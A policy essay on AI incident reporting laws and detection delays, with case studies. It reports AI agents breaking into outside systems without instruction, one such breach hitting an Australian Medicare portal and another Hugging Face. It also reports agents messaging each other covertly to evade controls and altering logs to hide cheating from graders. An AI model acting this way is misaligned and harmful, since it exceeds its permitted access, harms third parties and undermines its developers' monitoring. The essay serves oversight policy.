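# How governments can learn of AI incidents without waiting for the developer's report

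## Reporting deadlines and the delays they leave out

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused harm, or could have, and is sent to a body responsible for the system or with authority over it. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other hazardous industries have long relied on incident reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine of these industries and found that reports serve two main purposes. Engineers learn from them how to prevent further failures, and authorities use them to hold companies to account. A report can also alert a government while there is still time to contain the incident.

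In July 2025, by Wei and Heim's count, only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws. The American laws, and largely the European rules, rely on self-reporting, in which the developer finds an incident, determines whether it meets the legal definition and tells the authority. No report is made until the developer determines that the incident qualifies.

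Other people may learn of an incident before the developer does. If an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, breaks into a company's servers, that company may notice first. An outside researcher, the operator of the data centre, an evaluator or official working inside the developer, or one of the developer's employees may also notice first. An authority could also receive data directly from the developer's systems. How much any of these sources would add depends on how much delay the present laws allow and how many incidents go unreported under them.

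### Who must report

In all three states the duty falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California's law, SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025), covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties. For example, every three months they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents. The same is true in New York, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

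The report can be short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members of the public can file reports through the same mechanism. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional, so it can lawfully leave them unread.

California only encourages reports for models below the computing threshold. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, give an example of what this leaves out. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers demonstrated a computer worm that was powered by publicly available models running on local machines and changed its strategy as it spread. A model running on someone else's hardware sends no logs to its developer, so the developer has little to report even if the law applies.

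The EU's AI Act has two reporting regimes. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as AI that serves as a safety component of a medical device. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them. A Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign, sets deadlines in days for these reports.

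### What starts each clock

| Rule | Deadline | Event that starts the clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
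| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| All three states, imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses this risk | Any appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident | National market surveillance authority |
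| EU Code of Practice | 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; 10 for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

The event that starts the count matters more than the number of days. Under SB 53, the count starts from "discovering the critical safety incident". The statute does not specify what counts as discovery, so a developer could take it to mean the day an engineer first saw something odd or the day its lawyers concluded that the incident met the definition.

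When New York Governor Kathy Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her memo tied the 72-hour reporting deadline to the developer "having made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under that wording, the deadline would never start for a developer that never reached a determination. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds an alternative starting point, which is when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". It does not specify that the earlier date governs, though that is the natural reading.

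The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* drops the determination trigger and keeps only the reasonable-belief trigger, which a court can test against what the developer's staff knew on a given day. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In Europe, the reporting deadlines in days are maximums. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance treats an indirect link as enough. The Code of Practice has a looser trigger. A developer may know that somebody hacked a company before its reporting deadline starts to run, because it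 has not yet connected the hack to its own model.

In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no general US federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors, so the deadline again depends on the company's own decision. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal information, but an AI agent can do a lot inside a network without accessing any.

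### Break-ins that injure nobody

No deadline applies to an event outside the definition. California's term is "critical safety incident", and New York and Illinois copied it almost word for word. It has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from the materialisation of a "catastrophic risk";
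- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must be doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. New York adds that a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

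Suppose that during an internal test, an agent finds a flaw in the software that confines it, reaches the open internet, breaks into another company's servers and copies some files, all without being told to. This is a control incident, an event in which an agent breaches the limits its operator set without being instructed to. The agent does not steal weights. It escapes control, but nobody is killed or injured. It carries out a cyberattack without human oversight, which is on the list of catastrophic conduct, but the damage is far below $1 billion.

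The remaining category, deception, is the only one that requires no harm. Exploiting a software flaw is not obviously a deceptive technique, and tricking the victim's servers is not deception "against the frontier developer". The case for counting the episode as deception would be stronger if the agent had also falsified its logs to hide from its developer's monitors. Even then, the developer would be the first to judge whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

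*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concluded at the end of November 2026 that no actual breakout had yet clearly met the states' definition. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that the July breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows the law needs better requirements for sharing information. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called its failure to cover the breach a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

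A narrow definition has some advantages. Companies can establish death and bodily injury without much argument, and a state office with few AI specialists would struggle if it received a report for every agent that opened the wrong file. But the California legislature's findings describe the purpose as keeping authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks", and a definition that mostly requires casualties serves that purpose badly. Even the 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so outside the deception category, the urgent warning comes after someone is hurt or the catastrophe has begun. The statute's annual review of definitions will not fix this by itself, because it covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" but not "critical safety incident".

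The European definition is wider, but it may not be wide enough. It defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. A break-in that exposed medical records might well infringe fundamental rights. But according to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported rogue attacks exposed no personal data, and they think the definition arguably does not cover the Hugging Face breach.

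The Code of Practice goes further and expressly includes major cybersecurity breaches, such as cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, as AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains. The Commission has taken the same view, but only in non-binding guidance. The Code covers near misses, meaning events that created a foreseeable risk of an incident but did not become one, only as supporting data in a report on a serious incident.

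### Three delays

When an event does qualify for reporting, three delays precede any government response. Detection delay is the time from the event until someone notices it. Notification delay is the time from then until someone tells an authority, including any time spent deciding whether the event qualifies. Intake delay is the time from the report's arrival until an official who can act on it learns of it.

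In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a hospital supplier on 1 March. The developer's engineers notice on 10 April, and its lawyers decide on 24 April that the event must be reported. The company files on 9 May, the last day California allows if the deadline runs from the lawyers' decision. The report sits in a queue until an official reads it on 12 May, 72 days after the break-in, even though nobody missed a deadline.

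If New York's 72-hour deadline replaces the 15-day one, the developer reports on 27 April and the official knows by 30 April, on day 60. The deadline is four fifths shorter, but the total delay falls by a sixth. Illinois's trigger helps more. If what the engineers saw on 10 April already supported a reasonable belief, the report is due on 13 April and the official knows on day 46. Forty of those 46 days are detection delay, which a deadline counted from discovery cannot shorten.

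Long detection delays have already occurred. Matias and Zhang write that once OpenAI's breach became public in the summer of 2026, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. News of the breach prompted them to search for evidence that already existed. A reporting deadline may even weaken the incentive to search, since a company that doesn't look for incidents may never discover one it has to report.

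Delays after a developer sends its report get less attention than they should. The three state laws require officials to review developers' reports but set no deadline for doing so. In the most urgent cases the developer picks the recipient, who may be a local police officer who doesn't know how to respond to a rogue agent. Article 73 is stricter. It gives the market surveillance authority seven days from notification to take appropriate measures and requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately. A report can also go unread after it arrives. A month after discovering that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI notified the Australian government by writing to a general public inbox.

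### Speed, reliability and political feasibility

To account for these delays, we measure the *speed* of any channel by which a government might learn of an incident as the time from the event until an official who can act knows of it. Acting might mean warning other likely targets, ordering a company to shut an agent down, or calling in investigators. The time an email sits unread therefore counts as part of the delay.

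*Reliability* covers the incidents a channel misses, the false alarms it raises, and how independent the source is from the developer. Independence matters because a source that depends on the developer for pay, access or information is likely to miss what the developer misses and share some of its reasons for staying silent. Missed incidents are hard to count, but other industries suggest that no single source catches everything. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7%. AI incidents will probably be harder to capture, because a bird strike leaves visible damage and nobody has to admit fault to report it.

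*Political feasibility* covers whether an authority has the legal power to open the channel, what the channel costs and who pays, and who supports or opposes it. A fast channel may require a statute that no legislature will pass, or access that companies will fight in court.

A lower threshold for reporting catches more incidents but also produces more false alarms, which lengthen the queue and the intake delay. Penalties make a reporting duty credible, but they also make people careful about what they write down. Wei and Heim found that systems that aim at both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because a company will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They suggest separate systems for the two goals.

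### The case for self-reporting

Legislators had good reasons to start with the developer. It holds the logs, which show the agent's instructions, the commands it ran, the model version and often the model's written reasoning, while a victim sees strange traffic on its network. Hugging Face announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but it was OpenAI that revealed, five days later, that its own models were responsible. When a developer uses a model only internally, there may be no outside witness until something escapes.

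The developer also has the people who can interpret those logs. An agent that probes a server may be malfunctioning, following a customer's orders or taking part in an authorised security test, and these can look identical from outside. A hasty report can implicate the wrong company, prompt an investigation of a harmless experiment or reveal a security hole before anyone has fixed it. A few days of checking prevents some of these problems.

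Self-reporting is also cheap, because it needs no inspectors or new equipment. New York will recover the cost of running its system from the large frontier developers. If one of them fails to report, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Three states have already enacted a reporting duty, so it is much more politically feasible than any alternative that still needs a law.

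Logs help only if the developer keeps them, and LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, observes that the state laws do not specify what evidence developers must preserve. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission wants continuous record-keeping because the signs that lead up to an incident are often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a provider becomes aware of it. In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though OpenAI told the institute that it had formal internal response plans for AI safety incidents.

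The laws also partly address the worry about premature reports. California, New York and Illinois let a developer amend its report later, and Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete one first. The Commission has added that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts whether that will hold in practice. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation. An official who has to warn other hospitals or agencies needs to know that an intruder is active and roughly how it gets in, but can wait weeks for the developer's full account of why the model did it.

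## The Medicare portal breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, nor the country's security agencies noticed. The government learned of the breach only from an email OpenAI sent twelve weeks later. Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for AI incidents and no faster source of information, so it depended on the developer to find the breach and decide when to report it.

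The timing is unusually well documented because on 23 November the Minister for Government Services, Katy Gallagher, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from these documents. All dates below follow its use of Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
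|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5am | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber officials know | 92 |

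The detection delay was therefore about 54 days, the notification delay 29 days and the intake delay 9 days. OpenAI had documented the incident "by" 12 August, so its staff may have spotted it a little earlier. In that case, the detection delay would be a few days shorter and the notification delay a few days longer, with the same total.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, and several news reports said the email came 84 days later. That count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. The gap was 83 days when both dates are taken from the same country.

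### What the agent reached

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them.

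The agent first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it found that it could run commands on the server through the public reporting page without an account or password. It ran commands, read source code and technical information, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones while still looking for the spending figures. This was a control incident because nobody had told the agent to break in.

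OpenAI and the government agree that there is no evidence the agent reached anyone's medical records. According to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information it did reach "not particularly sensitive" and said that it had not been strongly protected and had since become public.

When Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he said that the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) noted that OpenAI's public account did not confirm this. But OpenAI had told Services Australia in its email two weeks before Albanese's announcement that the model had created "a small test file on the server". In its fuller public statement at the end of September, OpenAI acknowledged that the model wrote files.

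OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed any credentials, meaning passwords and access keys. Less than three weeks later, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. This change is more worrying because an agency that fixes the flaw but believes its credentials are safe may leave them unchanged, and anyone who obtains them could still get in.

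The purpose of the research is also in dispute. Albanese assumed there were commercial reasons for investigating how much Australia spends on particular medicines. OpenAI says the question came from a broad collection of training tasks meant to resemble what users ask.

### How OpenAI found the breach

OpenAI searched for past incidents only after its agents' breach of Hugging Face became known in July. The search covered what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By early October, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), OpenAI was using its own models to go through about 50 petabytes of data. This took some 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips that run AI models, and cost more than US$500,000 a day. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

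The relevant records had existed since 19 June. If the review began around 21 July, when OpenAI acknowledged its role in the Hugging Face breach, then nobody searched them for about a month, and the search took about three weeks. Better tools might shorten the search. The delay before it is harder to fix, because it ended only when another victim happened to notice an attack. If OpenAI had been checking its agents' activity as it happened, it could also have learned in June that its models would break into outside systems to finish a task, before the more serious breach in July.

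The same review turned up activity on other Australian sites, some of it much less clearly a breach:

- At the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model used a public crime-mapping tool and obtained configuration data and logs.
- At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this was meant to be accessible.
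- At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the material that agents downloaded appears to have been public, and their attempts to bypass access controls failed.

A lower reporting threshold would bring in many ambiguous cases like these.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, Information Age reported. That may be partly because the agent came in through a page built to take requests from strangers. In *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, said the main lesson was how long both OpenAI and the government took to detect the breach.

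Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none. That may well be right, but a parliamentary committee has little means of checking because the records are Anthropic's.

### Why OpenAI waited 29 days

Kwon explained to the committee that OpenAI had hoped to find out more about what had happened before contacting the organisations affected. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September in the United States, apologised for the access and for how the company handled its response. Kwon went further at the hearing, saying that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

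Some checking before reporting is reasonable, since a wrong report wastes an agency's time, but 29 days of checking did not produce an accurate report, given what OpenAI later said about credentials. Services Australia also did not need a finished investigation to start protecting itself. OpenAI probably knew where the flaw was, and how the agent had exploited it, when its security team wrote up the incident in August.

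Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the breach, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Altman may not have known about it, in which case information about the breach was also moving slowly inside OpenAI.

Albanese said that the company had taken "way too long" and that the way it gave notice was also unacceptable. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the episode "utterly unacceptable". The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, the government's own review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), judged the timing and method of the first disclosure "inadequate" but described OpenAI's engagement since then as constructive.

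### Nine days inside the government

OpenAI sent its email to an address where the public can report security flaws. It arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday in Australia, which was mid-morning on Wednesday in California. Staff checked the inbox once a day, but nobody noticed the message on Thursday. The cybersecurity team found it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

After the weekend, on Monday 14 September, the team began checking whether the flaw was real, and the agency's chief information security officer told other technology executives about "a potential vulnerability". Work to secure the portal was already underway. On Tuesday the team confirmed the flaw with help from penetration testers, specialists who attack systems to find weaknesses. Bot Mutiny, again citing the Guardian, reports that Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber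 intelligence agency, the same day.

The news did not reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute until 19 September. OpenAI had offered in its email to brief the agency's security staff, but Services Australia first contacted the company for details twelve days later, on 22 September. Gallagher said the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI that Tuesday.

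The length of the intake delay depends on which official response was needed. Someone who could repair the portal knew about the breach after a day and a half. The Signals Directorate, which could look for the same problem elsewhere in government, knew after five days. The people who could question OpenAI at a senior level, or ask what else its agents had entered, knew after nine days.

OpenAI's framing of its message probably contributed. It wrote to report a "security vulnerability", and agency staff treated it as one by checking that the flaw existed and then starting to fix it. That would be a sensible response to a hobbyist's bug report, but here the agent had already used the flaw, and it was more urgent to find out whether the agent was still active and where else it had been. The email contained the essential facts, so a reader who knew what a control incident was might have escalated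 it on Friday.

PM&C's review similarly found that the government's procedures were well designed for malicious cyber activity but not for novel incidents of this kind. Officials were unsure whether the event was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early. The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready to.

### What Australia did next

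The government closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. It set up a taskforce to investigate the breach and consider whether OpenAI had committed an offence (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). It also told departments to review the security of their outdated computer systems (CNA, 2026, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*). OpenAI created its own Australian taskforce (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

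PM&C ran the rapid review with five other bodies, including Services Australia, whose handling of the email was part of the problem. The government released 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted them all. The most relevant is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", including for misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents. Another is for staff exchanges and placements with AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) adds that the government is weighing a "failure to prevent" offence, which might apply to a company whose agent broke the law without anyone there intending it.

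None of this yet obliges a developer to report anything. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A reporting duty looks politically easier than most AI regulation, because OpenAI and Anthropic both told the parliamentary committee that they would welcome one. Their support is less surprising given that a deadline would have required little of OpenAI in this case.

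### What a deadline would have saved

If Australia had required a report within 72 hours of discovery, and the breach had counted as a reportable incident, OpenAI's email would have been due on 15 August. With the same nine-day intake delay, national officials would have learned of the breach on 24 August, 26 days sooner than they did.

| Scenario | Detection delay | Notification delay | Intake delay | Total days |
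|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 | 29 | 9 | 92 |
| Report 15 days after discovery | 54 | 15 | 9 | 78 |
| Report 72 hours after discovery | 54 | 3 | 9 | 66 |
| Report 72 hours after discovery, intake cut to one day | 54 | 3 | 1 | 58 |
| Alert on the day of the breach, sent to the same inbox | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

Saving those 26 days would have mattered, because the flaw was open to anyone who found it and the credentials the agent had retrieved may still have worked. But a delay of 66 days would have remained, including 54 days before the deadline began to run. A deadline that ran from the developer's determination that the event qualified might have saved no time. OpenAI meant to report once its investigation was complete, and if it had also waited until then to make that determination, the email of 10 September could have met the deadline.

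A later case came close to testing faster notification. On 29 September OpenAI discovered that its agents had accessed a New South Wales government website in June, including non-public historical data on bushfires. It told the state government and the Signals Directorate after a 48-hour review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). The delay between discovery and notification fell from 29 days in the Medicare case to about two. But the warning still came at least 93 days after the event, ten more than in the Medicare case, because OpenAI took longer to discover the access.

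The largest time saving has to come from someone noticing sooner, whether at the developer, the victim or elsewhere. But a faster source would not have helped much if its alert had gone to the same place. If an automatic warning had been sent to the Services Australia inbox at the moment of the breach and handled in the same way, it would have reached national officials on 28 June. The nine days of intake delay, a tenth of the total in the real case, would have been the entire delay.

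An inbox that staff check once a day is adequate for reports that are already weeks old, but an alert about an agent that is still active needs to go to someone who is on duty at 2.42am, can tell a break-in from a bug report, and has the authority to call the developer and warn other agencies before the weekend.

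## The Hugging Face breach and alerts from affected organisations

Hugging Face, unlike Services Australia, noticed that agents had broken into its systems. The company runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. It cut the intruders off within two and a half days and told law enforcement and the public before OpenAI realised that the agents were its own. But Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were, so nobody could tell OpenAI to stop them, and OpenAI's tests continued for another six days.

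Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July and a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI released a technical report on 26 August.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Agents stuck on tasks like these guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. To reach Hugging Face, they exploited previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI ran, used access keys that other people had left exposed online, and worked from third parties' servers.

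| Date | Inside OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | |
| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to the agents and let the test continue | |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload an internal server; staff find that it has an intruder | |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | |
| 11 July | | Agents enter production systems |
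| 13 July | | The company cuts off their access |
| 16 July | | The company discloses the breach and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to stop the tests | |
| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible | The company confirms matching evidence |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | |

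### Warning signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI kept many of its agents off the open internet and gave them an internal server from which they could download software. In May, agents whose tasks depended on missing files began leaving notes for one another on that server. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using this message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. This was a control incident, and it happened 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face.

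On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using the message board to move through the network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, counts this among several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity caused the server to fail. The next day, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood that the agents were communicating with each other, or why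 it mattered.

OpenAI's staff therefore noticed a lot, but different people saw different parts and nobody treated them as one incident. The company now says such behaviour may not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Australian officials had a similar difficulty with the Medicare email.

The July outage was a near miss. If a law had required OpenAI to report it within 72 hours of the discovery on 5 July, an authority would have learned of it by 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. Neither the state laws nor the EU's Code of Practice requires such a report.

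OpenAI's investigation also produced some evidence on the deception category in California's law. Models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from an automated grader. OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, and none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors relied on. A regulator could argue that tricking a grader subverts the developer's controls, but it would still have to show that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk and that the test was not designed to elicit it.

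### What Hugging Face knew

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out real threats from its security alerts. The model detected the intrusion by analysing several signals together. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the agents entered on Saturday 11 July and that the company cut them off on Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

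By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected working credentials for several of its internal services. The only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test.

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because of the real attack commands in them. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. A hospital or a small business probably could not have done the same.

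Hugging Face said in its disclosure of Thursday 16 July that it had reported the incident to "law enforcement agencies", but did not say which ones or when. Law enforcement knew of the incident by the fifth day after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, and perhaps as early as the second.

Hugging Face recognised that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the attack from start to finish, and that the agent seemed to be built on a tool for security research. It did not know which model powered the agent, but suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an openly available model without safeguards. In both cases, the company assumed that somebody had set out to attack it. Police reading the disclosure would have looked for a criminal and had no reason to ask an AI developer whether one of its tests had gone wrong. As late as 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face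 says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) presented the event as a milestone in AI-led hacking.

### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.) OpenAI, which had developed the attacker, and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence, but OpenAI was asking as a possible victim.

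Two days later another alert led OpenAI to agents that were breaking into its own infrastructure. Staff saw no link to Hugging Face at first. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside company, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because its attacker had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

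OpenAI would probably have reached this point on 20 July even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing, because its own alert led it to the credentials. Hugging Face's detection ended the intrusion a week earlier but did not stop the agents. OpenAI began to shut down the ExploitGym runs only on the evening of 19 July, after agents had used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access to its server. They had also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool.

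Hugging Face's alarm had wider effects once OpenAI admitted its role, prompting the search that uncovered the Medicare breach. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during testing, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A report from one victim can therefore lead to the discovery of many incidents that other victims had not noticed or reported.

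### Why a victim makes a good source

An affected organisation is one, other than the developer, whose systems or services an agent has entered or misused. It can see harm in its own systems that the developer may not know about, and it can report that harm without the developer's permission. It also wants the intrusion to stop, while the developer may hesitate to interrupt an expensive training run or admit that its model broke into someone's servers.

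An affected organisation may also have a legal duty to report an incident, whether or not any AI law applies. US rules can require it to report material cybersecurity incidents and breaches of personal information. The EU's NIS2 directive, a general cybersecurity law, requires organisations in important sectors to send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. The Code of Practice gives an AI developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, so a victim covered by NIS2 could have to report before the developer does.

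These reports go to cybersecurity agencies, data protection authorities, financial regulators or the people affected, so an AI regulator may never see them. The person filing the report describes an intrusion and may not know that an AI agent carried it out, let alone that nobody had told it to. Hugging Face could report that an AI agent was involved because it is an AI company. Services Australia treated its incident as a software flaw even after OpenAI had told it that a model was responsible.

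Victims also have reasons to stay quiet. A breach embarrasses them, may expose them to lawsuits and can reveal that their security was lax. Some depend on AI companies for business. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but Hugging Face still disclosed the breach, before anyone knew who was behind it.

### Recipients that noticed nothing

On 18 July, while OpenAI was still unaware of its role in the Hugging Face breach, an Anthropic model invented a witness statement and sent it to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it make up and carry out tasks on randomly chosen webpages, one of which had a form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer.

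Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). It is debatable whether the model exceeded these limits, but it did not hack into anything.

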